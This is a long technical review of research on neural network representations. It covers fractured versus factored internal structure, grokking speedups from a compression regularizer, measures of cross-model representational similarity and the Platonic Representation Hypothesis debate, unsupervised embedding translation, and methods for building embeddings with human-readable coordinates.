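Poor internal structure may not be the main cause of forgetting. The blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites studies in which networks got worse at an earlier task but kept the relevant information in their early layers. Retraining the output layers restored performance fairly easily. However, a layer can retain information about a task in a fractured form.

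### Objections and replies

The trained skull network might be orderly in some other set of directions, just as the toy vectors kept their structure when rotation made their coordinates unreadable. Kumar and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis, which rotates each layer to the directions of greatest variance. The trained network's patterns became slightly more orderly but were still far less orderly than the evolved network's. They also varied the weights in random directions, which again distorted the trained skull and preserved the evolved one's symmetry.

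The random sweeps are better evidence about symmetry than about separate parts. If every neuron in a layer were symmetric, every weighted sum of them would be too, so the symmetry would remain under any rotation. But a random direction will seldom match the one combination of weights that changes only the mouth, so the sweeps could miss that combination even if it exists.

The network design is also unusual because it uses a mixture of sine, Gaussian and other activation functions taken from Picbreeder. Kumar and colleagues got similarly disorganised neurons from networks that used only the standard ReLU function. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), an outside group, found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that other aspects of the design matter more. When they kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained the other weights from random values, many neurons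 became symmetric. They also pruned a densely connected network by repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer and retraining the rest. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns clearer.

Both results show that gradient descent can find more orderly structure if the wiring is right. But the right wiring is hard to find, because the best number of layers varied from picture to picture.

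Judging order by eye is another weakness. Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print, although they published all of them. Do and colleagues replaced the human judge with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. They changed each non-zero weight slightly, asked the model whether the picture still showed a skull, and calculated the share of weights for which it said yes. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, butterfly and apple, while the new method always scored above 0. But a weight passes this test if changing it has no effect, so the score measures resistance to damage more than meaningful control.

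Picbreeder's users also kept the pictures they liked, and people tend to like symmetry. The skull could therefore be an unusual case in which a tidy solution exists. Do and colleagues tested their method on pictures from other sources and again found symmetric neurons, though the structure was weaker in scenes with several objects or complicated backgrounds.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the absence of a target matters more than the choice of algorithm. They cite a 2011 study in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks with Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks, which hints at fracture.

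*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced Picbreeder's users with vision-language models. After 2,000 sessions, none of the AI-guided collections was as visually varied as the human one. The study measured the pictures and not the neurons, so it doesn't show whether human choices produced the orderly structure.

The most serious limitation is that each network draws only one picture. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might learn that all skulls are symmetric and use one mechanism for both sides. Do and colleagues trained one network on three different pictures, and it lost the orderly structure even with their pruning. But three unrelated pictures are a poor test of this idea because they give a network little to reuse.

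### Training a network to have compressible activations

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to produce unified factored representations with gradient descent. Two of the four authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also wrote the 2025 paper, so this is not an independent test of the hypothesis.

Their method adds a second network, a unified factored organizer or UFO. It is an autoencoder that compresses the main network's activations to a few numbers, often just two, and then tries to rebuild them. The main network minimises

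$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\hat r_k - r_k\|^2$$

where each $r_k$ is one of $K$ vectors of $n$ activations, $\hat r_k$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty starts at zero so that the main network can begin learning its task. Each neuron's activations are first scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise the main network could reduce the penalty just by shrinking them.

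The autoencoder trains only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Suppose four activations have squared errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6. The main network's penalty is based on the average of all four, 0.7. If the autoencoder trains on the better half, it learns only from the first two, so the main network has to make the other two more regular. An autoencoder that trained on all four would adapt mostly to the irregular ones, which would weaken the pressure on the main network.

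On the Picbreeder butterfly, successful runs produced more symmetric neurons than ordinary training did. Results varied with the random seed, and some runs drew the butterfly badly. Even the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One of them also had many redundant neurons, although redundancy is supposed to be a sign of fracture.

Activations can be compressible without being factored. The 2025 paper distinguished a unified factored representation from the shortest description of the data. The most compact network for drawing a skull might have no separate control for the mouth, because the mouth never moves in the picture. Sheppard and colleagues judged the butterfly networks by how their neurons looked and didn't report weight sweeps, which could have revealed separate controls.

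### Faster grokking

Sheppard and colleagues ran a numerical test on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to solve new ones only much later. The task was division modulo 97, where the answer to $x/y$ is the number $z$ for which $zy$ leaves remainder $x$ after division by 97. For example, 3/5 is 20, because 20 × 5 = 100 = 97 + 3. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the other half.

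The transformer can memorise the training answers, but it needs a general rule to solve the other problems. In one ordinary run, it solved 99% of the training problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 steps to solve 99% of the others. That run used weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every step and is known to speed up grokking. Orderly patterns form gradually inside the network before the apparently sudden grokking, and the UFO is meant to strengthen them early.

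The table gives the median number of steps to 99% accuracy on new problems. An attention weight measures how much the transformer uses information from one position in the sequence when it processes another. "Selective" means the autoencoder trained only on the activations or attention weights it reconstructed best. All eight runs succeeded except where the table gives a different number.

| What the autoencoder compresses | Selective | Trained on everything | Never trained | Selective, no weight decay |
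|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron's activations across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8) | 79,000 | 92,000 | only 1 of 8 succeeded |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | only 1 of 8 succeeded | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
| A layer's neurons on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 | 66,000 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 | 16,000 |

Without an autoencoder, the median was 98,000 steps with weight decay and 1,255,000 without it. The best UFO took 8,000 steps with weight decay, about 12 times as fast as weight decay alone, and 11,000 steps without it, 114 times as fast as an unregularized network. The second ratio is larger mostly because its baseline is slower. Weight decay alone gave a 13-fold speedup over that baseline.

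The controls show that selective training helps, since it was faster than training on everything in all four cases. But an autoencoder with fixed random weights also made grokking up to three times faster. So some of the benefit comes from forcing activations through a narrow bottleneck, whether or not the autoencoder has learned what regular activations look like.

The comparison with weight decay probably favors the UFO. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the UFO's settings by trial and error but used only one strength of weight decay. They chose that strength partly because it reliably led to grokking at around 100,000 steps, and didn't look for the one that made grokking fastest.

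The speedups also include only the transformer's steps, not the computation needed to train and run the autoencoder. Going by the stated layer sizes, the autoencoder in the fastest version has about 2.4 million parameters, and the transformer about 0.4 million. The autoencoder processes only 40 vectors per step, so it probably adds less computation than its size suggests. The autoencoder that compresses a layer's attention weights has only about 400 parameters, yet it made grokking 7.5 times faster in the runs with weight decay. This result is arguably more impressive, because such a small autoencoder can hardly add enough computation to cancel out the gain.

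### What is known about language models

Sheppard and colleagues did not test UFOs on language models. The fastest version needs a fixed slot for every possible input, which is feasible for 9,312 division problems but not for text. The versions that compress a whole layer don't need these slots, but they still assume that every sequence has the same length and that each position has a fixed role. Unlike division modulo 97, which follows one exact rule, language has many exceptions, and a penalty on irregular activations might make them harder to learn.

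The evidence that language models have fractured representations comes partly from their mistakes. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed to replace chosen words in a sentence. That comparison is harder to interpret, because replacing words in a sentence can also conflict with its grammar.

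Kumar and colleagues say that GPT-4's correct answers might come from better coverage while its internal representation remains fractured. The skull example shows that this is possible, but it also means that behaviour can't establish whether a representation is fractured. Still, if mistakes are evidence of fracture, correct answers should be at least some evidence against it.

The evidence from studies of the models' internals is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which a transformer trained on the board game Othello, and language models doing arithmetic, relied on many narrow rules instead of one general method. Sheppard and colleagues cite more encouraging studies that found orderly, low-dimensional arrangements for counting, colours and days of the week.

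*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a reason to expect orderly internal structure when the data come from several parts that evolve independently given what the model has seen. The model can then track each part in its own subspace, at right angles to the others. For three parts with three states each, this would take 6 dimensions, instead of the 27 needed to track every combination. The paper reports that transformers trained on synthetic data of this kind learn such representations, but real text seldom divides into such independent parts.

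Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the findings may be mixed because models form unified representations of topics with plenty of data and fractured representations of topics with little. Testing this requires intervening inside one model on both kinds of topic. For example, researchers could alter the activations a model uses to add pencils and check whether its answers about chickens change in the same way. Researchers would still need such a test even if large models come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, because the models could all share the same fractures.

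## Comparing the representations of different models

If capable models with different designs and training data learn the same representation, good training may tend towards that representation. Similarity to other models' representations would then be a sign of quality, and people could check it without a list of true factors or future tasks. But models can also learn similar representations because people build them alike, and some measures of similarity give high scores even to random numbers.

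### Comparing vectors of different lengths

One model may output 768 numbers per input and another 4,096, so researchers can't compare their vectors by subtracting one from the other. Instead, they give both models the same inputs and compare how the two sets of vectors are arranged. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give photographs to the vision model and the matching captions to the language model.

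Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. The most common version has three steps:

1. Compute each model's vectors for the same $n$ inputs and subtract that model's average vector.
2. For each model, fill an $n$-by-$n$ table with the dot products between all pairs of inputs. Call the tables $K$ and $L$.
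3. Compare the tables entry by entry:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The tables are the same size however long the vectors are. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, the result is the cosine of the angle between them, and it ranges from 0 to 1. These are the scores when we compare the original toy vectors for the mouse, elephant, bicycle and truck with the output of four other encoders:

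| Other encoder's output | CKA |
|---|---|
| Kind and size, rotated by 45 degrees | 1 |
| Kind, size and their product | 0.82 |
| Kind and size, with size stretched by 5 | 0.73 |
| Kind only | 0.71 |

Rotating all the vectors or multiplying them by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching one coordinate can change it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to be sensitive to stretching. They proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear change can't distinguish between representations with at least as many independent coordinates as inputs, because a linear map can turn any one of them into any other.

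The drawback is that the stretched vectors score only 0.73, although they contain the same information and work equally well with a linear readout. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that claims about representations are incomplete until people specify which changes count as harmless.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. For each input, the tester finds the $k$ nearest other inputs in each model, counts how many are on both lists and divides by $k$. The score is the average over all inputs. Suppose $k$ is 2, a vision model places a photograph of a mouse nearest to those of a rat and a hamster, and a language model places its caption nearest to those of a rat and a computer keyboard. The lists share one of two entries, so this input scores 0.5. The distances don't affect the score as long as the same inputs are nearest.

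### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that a network trained on either one learns a model of the world that produced both.

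Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models using mutual nearest neighbours. Models that did well on a range of other vision tasks resembled one another, while weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models on photographs and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. Language models with more overlap also did better on commonsense and mathematics questions.

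The overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference between the models.

They suggested three causes of convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are better able to find the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions. (The skull network that gradient descent trained was much less orderly than the evolved one, so the preference for simplicity may not always be strong.)

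They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which each event has exactly one picture and one description. Some contrastive training methods lead to dot products that equal, up to a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together in time. If a mouse and a cheese each appear 10% of the time, and together 5% of the time, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is 1.6. The pictures and the descriptions occur together equally often, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same dot products.

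Pictures and sentences carry different information. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues therefore expect image and language models to have similar representations only to the extent that their inputs share information, and they found that more detailed captions increased the similarity.

### Correcting for width and depth

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that CKA tends to be higher for larger models even when their vectors are unrelated. For two sets of random vectors with $d$ coordinates each and $n$ inputs, the expected CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.16 for 200 coordinates and 0.80 for 4,096. When there are many more coordinates than inputs, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. Both tables of similarities between inputs then have large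 numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike.

Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level. For $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, it is $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, each neighbour in one model has a 10 in 1,000 chance of also being a neighbour in the other, so the expected overlap is 0.01.

Depth inflates both measures because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 32-layer models have 1,024, so the deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

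Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling:

1. Compute the score for the true pairs of photographs and captions, including any search for the best layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the photographs, using the same order for every layer, and repeat the whole computation.
3. Do this many times (200 in their tests on artificial data), and set a threshold $\tau$ that about 95% of the scores don't exceed.
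4. Convert the true score $s$ to $\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$.

A CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 falls to 0.25, whereas a neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.012 only falls to 0.15.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after correction, so the models agreed on which inputs were close but not on how close. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because representations with the same distances must also have the same neighbours.

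### Whether the correction removes a real trend

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied that the correction itself could have removed the trend in CKA. A layer's chance level depends on how many directions its vectors spread over, so it varies between layers. The threshold mostly reflects the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best.

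Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.50 and the threshold is 0.20, so its corrected score is 0.38. A larger model's best layer scores 0.60, but another of its layers raises the threshold to 0.45. Its corrected score is 0.27, even though the best match has improved. If the best layer's own threshold is still 0.20, correcting that layer alone gives 0.50.

Shi and colleagues found large effects of this kind in three of four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA with vision models:

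| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

Their results don't establish convergence either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each. On LLaMA-1, correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, which Shi and colleagues hadn't predicted. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations and scaled vectors to length 1. Without the clipping, the trends at the middle layer of BLOOMZ changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual nearest neighbours, so even the trend that survived the shuffling test can depend on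 preprocessing.

### Neighbours, links and distances

The overlap between two models' nearest neighbours also depends on how many inputs the neighbours are drawn from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found the ten nearest neighbours of the same 1,024 Wikipedia items in larger and larger collections. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 within the original set to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million.

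In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles near it, and both models find them. In a large one, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make and model. An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, but identical representations would agree in a collection of any size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine detail. They also found that overlap rises with language ability but levels off for recent models.

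Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the fixed number of neighbours, since the ten nearest items in a larger collection cover a smaller region. Overlap stayed roughly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. But some of their own results support Koepke and colleagues. As a collection grew from 256 to 16,384 photographs, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between Pythia models trained from different random starts hardly changed, so a finer comparison doesn't have to lower the score if two models agree in detail.

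*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that contrasting local and global agreement mixes up two questions. Mutual nearest neighbours depends only on which items are close, but CKA also depends on distances. The paper therefore tests global structure without comparing distances. It uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all items with the smallest total length, and measures the share of links that appear in both models' trees. This share generally rose with the models' ability, even after the shuffling correction.

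They then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between models. A link that is 20% longer in one model gets a weight of 0.83 under their most tolerant setting and almost 0 under stricter ones. Agreement fell and the trend flattened as the settings became stricter, for both neighbours and trees.

The tree may capture less of the global structure than it seems to. For items at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line, the tree links 0 to 1, 1 to 5 and 5 to 6. Only the middle link shows how the two groups are arranged, because the others join nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined nearest neighbours. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but this overlap showed no clear trend with size.

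Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a reason why models agree more on which objects are neighbours than on the distances between them. Suppose every model represents an elephant as "animal" plus "large", but with different strengths for each attribute. The distances will differ between models, but objects that share many attributes will usually stay close. They also found that models agree more about common words than rare ones, which fits the idea that vectors learned from few examples are noisy.

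Their account also suggests that part of the width effect is real. With more coordinates, the directions for different attributes can be closer to right angles and interfere less, which would make the models' similarities more alike.

### Translating embeddings without paired data

If two embedding spaces have the same structure, it should be possible to translate between them without seeing the same text in both. The toy vectors show why this is hard: their four points form a square, so someone who sees only unlabelled points can't tell whether another model has rotated them by 90 degrees. Real embeddings form less regular clouds, and the shape of these clouds can help to match points between models.

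Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used this in a method called vec2vec. It trains networks that map each model's embeddings into a shared space and from there into either model's space. The training has several goals:

- Other networks, trained to detect translations, shouldn't be able to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding should return to its starting point after a trip through the shared space, or after translation to the other model and back.
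- Translation should preserve the dot products between embeddings.

A translated embedding counted as correct if the nearest of the target model's embeddings of 8,192 texts was the one for the same text. GTR, GTE, E5 and Granite are text models, while CLIP was also trained on images.

| Translation | Test texts | Cosine with the true embedding | Right embedding nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.80 | 99% |
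| GTE to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.75 | 91% |
| E5 to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.74 | 82% |
| Granite to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.78 | 35% |
| GTE to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.62 | 0% |
| Granite to GTR | Medical records | 0.74 | 60% |
| GTE to GTR | Medical records | 0.69 | 12% |

The cosine alone would be misleading here. When translating embeddings from Granite to GTE, a simpler matching method achieved a cosine of 0.85 but almost never found the right embedding, while vec2vec achieved 0.87 and found it 95% of the time. Some pairs of models were also too easy to be a useful test. GTE and E5, for example, both build on BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without any translation.

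Jha and colleagues normally trained the method on a million embeddings from each model. The two sets came from the same dataset of questions and answers but had no texts in common. When they used only 50,000 GTE embeddings, accuracy from GTE to GTR was still 81%, but with 10,000 it was 1%. Training was unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

Translation is also a security risk, because someone who steals a database of embeddings can translate them into the space of a known model and recover information about the texts. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that this recovered information from up to 80% of 50 company emails.

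Picking the right text out of 8,192 requires fairly detailed agreement between the models' representations, so vec2vec is good evidence that text models with similar training share structure. It is weaker evidence for a representation common to all kinds of data, since the results with CLIP were much worse. The translator can also change the distances between texts, so its success doesn't show that the original distances match.

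### Whether agreement is evidence of quality

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between networks with random weights. Untrained networks can still preserve similarities between their inputs, such as shared words, and networks with similar designs may do so in similar ways. Both averages may also include some chance agreement, because neither was corrected for it.

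The trained models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), and mutual nearest neighbours showed the same pattern. In mathematics, CKA showed the opposite. Agreement was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that. The models seem to process questions in similar ways but produce answers differently.

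Two models trained on the same data can agree because both learned the same misleading cue, such as recognising dogs by the grass they stand on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection, that scores based on covariance can count spurious correlation as genuine representation. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that the available hardware favours certain designs. Either could make models converge even if other good representations exist.

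Larger models tend to show more agreement and perform better, so model size could explain the link between agreement and performance. Stronger evidence would come from models of the same size that share as little data and design as possible, with untrained copies for comparison.

Even then, models can share a representation that leaves out something useful. Two encoders that each output only kind have a CKA of 1 with each other but 0.71 with an encoder that also represents size, although the third encoder is useful for more tasks.

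## Building embeddings whose coordinates people can read

Two models can agree closely even if nobody knows what any of their coordinates stand for. To test whether coordinates have meanings that people recognise, researchers usually use word intrusion, a task that *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) describes as the de facto evaluation.

### Spotting the intruder

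To test whether people can read a coordinate of a word embedding, a tester lists the words with the highest values on it, adds a word with a low value, and asks someone to find this intruder. In an example from *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), the words are "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity", and the intruder is "identity". If people can find the intruder, the other words presumably have something in common. With five words, random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

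Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, ran the task on 300 coordinates of each of six embeddings. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. Two of the six, GloVe and word2vec, are ordinary embeddings, learned from which words occur near each other. The other four are versions of these two made sparse (most values are zero) and non-negative.

| Starting embedding | Original | Sparse version from 2015 | SPINE |
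|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

People did little better than guessing on the ordinary embeddings, but their answers weren't random. All three people chose the same word for 22% of the GloVe questions, whereas random answers would match only 4% of the time. They apparently found patterns unrelated to the coordinate. For example, the leading words of one GloVe coordinate were "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational", so many people would probably pick "kashmir" whatever the intruder was.

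### Why zeros and positive numbers help

People usually describe something by naming a few properties it has. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a description of Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges but not that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. A sparse, non-negative vector has the same form, with a few properties present and the rest at zero.

Sparsity alone does not make coordinates readable. Each rotated toy vector contains a zero and the originals contain none, so a method that favours zeros would choose the rotated version, even though its first coordinate runs from the mouse to the truck. Ruling out negative numbers prevents a coordinate from having unrelated things at its two ends. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) found that even after independent component analysis, coordinates were usually interpretable in only one direction.

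SPINE is an autoencoder that converts each 300-number word vector into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 and is trained to rebuild the original vector from them. Training penalizes any coordinate whose average over all words is above 0.15. Setting a coordinate to 0.15 for every word would avoid this penalty, so a second penalty adds $z(1-z)$ for each value $z$. For a given coordinate, this second penalty is 0.13 per word if every value is 0.15, but zero if 15% of the values are 1 and the rest are 0.

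The 2015 vectors were also sparse and non-negative but scored much lower, so these properties don't guarantee readable coordinates. Part of SPINE's lead may come from tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings using an automatic measure of how well a coordinate's top words go together, which is close to what word intrusion tests.

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) objects that word intrusion requires human effort for every evaluation and gives only a yes-or-no result for each coordinate. The test also doesn't show what a middling value means, because people see only the words with the highest values and one from near the bottom.

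### Coherence, with a language model as judge

A sparse coordinate can still respond to a handful of unrelated words. Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, therefore penalise coordinates whose words are far apart. If coordinate $j$ has the value $M_{ij}$ for word $i$, the word's weight is $v_i = M_{ij}^2 / \sum_k M_{kj}^2$, and the coordinate's spread is

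$$\sum_i v_i\,\|r_i - \bar r\|^2$$

where $r_i$ is the word's vector and $\bar r$ is the weighted average of all the vectors. If a coordinate responds equally to two words and to nothing else, its spread is 1 when the words are 2 apart and 25 when they are 10 apart. A matching penalty on each word encourages it to use coordinates that respond to similar words. Further terms require every word to have a coordinate that suits it, and every coordinate to have a word that needs it.

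The test used a small language model with a vocabulary of 2,000 common words and 256 non-negative coordinates per word. Claude Opus 4.7 was given the top ten words for each coordinate and judged whether all ten belonged to one category. In the first training run, it accepted 81 of the 256 coordinates, and none from a comparison embedding that was also non-negative but had no coherence penalty. Over five runs, the average number accepted was 87.6 with the penalty and 0 without it.

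The zero partly reflects a strict standard. One rejected coordinate's top words included Scotland, Australia, Wales, Cardiff, Ireland, Virginia, India and Pennsylvania, along with "moving" and "located". Gaukstad and colleagues say that if they counted such cases, nearly all of the coherent embedding's coordinates would pass too. They also advise caution about the judge's exact numbers.

The 81 accepted coordinates are less informative than 81 distinct labels would be. Eleven stand for numbers and eight for years, so a reader can't tell from the label of one year coordinate how it differs from the other seven. The judge also sometimes mislabelled coordinates. For example, it labelled one "two-digit numbers" even though the coordinate's top words include 8.

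A language model can instead do word intrusion, a task with a right answer and a known score for random guessing. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, GPT-3.5's results were consistent with human annotators'. But the experimenters had to repeat each question with the intruder in all five positions, and a larger model scored much higher on the same independent components. These scores are therefore better for comparing embeddings judged by the same model than for estimating how many coordinates are readable.

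Gaukstad and colleagues also used a check that didn't need a judge. They counted the coordinates for which more than half of the top 20 words fell in a single word's neighbourhood in an ordinary embedding. The average count was 77.4 with the coherence penalty and 1.0 without it. This is evidence that coherence helps, but the comparison embedding had no sparsity penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that coherence works better than sparsity for words. They did compare the two penalties on pictures of a rotated 6. Every coordinate favoured a particular range of angles with the coherence penalty, compared with 63% with a sparsity penalty.

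### Coordinates that answer questions

A question-based embedding starts with the meanings of its coordinates, whereas all these methods produce coordinates first and look for meanings afterwards. Each coordinate in a question-based embedding corresponds to a yes-or-no question about the text, and its value is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The questions and the first text below come from *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026).

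| Text | Is it about health? | Is it about politics? | Does it describe research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A study shows that exercise is good for health. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parliament cut the hospital budget. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A survey measured trust in parliament. | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every pair of texts has a cosine similarity of 0.5, but for different reasons. The exercise study and the hospital budget share health, the budget and the survey share politics, and the exercise study and the survey share research. An ordinary embedding could give the same three scores without showing what each pair has in common. But three yes-or-no questions can produce only eight different vectors, so a useful embedding needs many more questions.

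Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach as QA-Emb in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*. Training consists of choosing questions, without changing any model's weights. They asked GPT-4 for questions that might help predict brain activity and got 674. Two smaller language models then answered each question about every ten-word stretch of the stories that three people had listened to in a brain scanner, and a linear model predicted the scanner's readings from the answers.

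The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the real readings, 26% better than an older readable embedding with 985 coordinates. For one listener, 29 questions were enough to beat the older embedding, with a correlation of 0.122 against 0.118. A person can read all 29 questions and see from the weights which brain regions respond to, for example, descriptions of a physical setting. QA-Emb also did slightly better than BERT, but worse than the best opaque language model.

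The main drawback is that each text requires one call to a language model per question. Benara and colleagues therefore trained a single small model to predict all 674 answers at once. It gave the same answer as the language model 88.5% of the time, and the brain predictions were almost as good. The match may be less impressive than it sounds, because the answer to most questions about a ten-word passage is probably no.

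### From a list of questions to a hierarchy

*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) introduced CQG-MBQA, which generates questions by contrasting groups of texts and trains a model to answer them. Oda and colleagues report that CQG-MBQA scored 77.6 on sentence similarity, compared with 65.2 for an adapted version of QA-Emb, and 30.0 on document search, compared with 17.2.

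Oda and colleagues extended CQG-MBQA to produce questions at four levels of detail:

1. They embedded about 6.8 million texts with an existing opaque model and grouped them into 40 clusters. They then divided each cluster into five, and repeated this twice more, which gave 200, 1,000 and 4,996 clusters.
2. For each cluster, they showed GPT-4o-mini some texts from inside it and others from outside, many of them from the three nearest clusters. It wrote ten questions whose answers should be yes for the texts inside and no for the others.
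3. They tested each question on five new texts from inside the cluster and five from outside. Its quality is the share of yes answers inside minus the share outside, so a question with four yes answers inside and one outside scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When two questions were nearly the same, they removed the one with lower quality.
4. They linked each question to a more general one from the level above, using a model that estimates whether one statement implies another. For example, a question about species of flies can have a parent question about insects.
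5. For each question, they trained a small network to predict the answer from the opaque embedding. The coordinate is 1 if the predicted probability of yes exceeds a threshold.

This left 213 questions at the top level, 861 at the next, then 3,462 and 13,914.

### How many questions a person has to read

Nobody can read 13,914 answers for every text. Oda and colleagues define cognitive load as the number of questions that a person has to check to understand a result. For a pair of sentences, this is the number of questions answered yes for both:

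$$\big|\{\,i : u_i = 1 \text{ and } v_i = 1\,\}\big|$$

In the three-question example, the load is 1 for every pair. For a cluster, the count includes only questions answered yes for every text in it. For a search, it includes only those answered yes for both the query and the top result.

The scores below are averages over several datasets, with a threshold of 0.5. Similarity is the rank correlation with people's ratings, clustering measures how well the groups match known categories, and search measures how close relevant documents are to the top of the results. All scores are multiplied by 100.

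| Embedding | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| Level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
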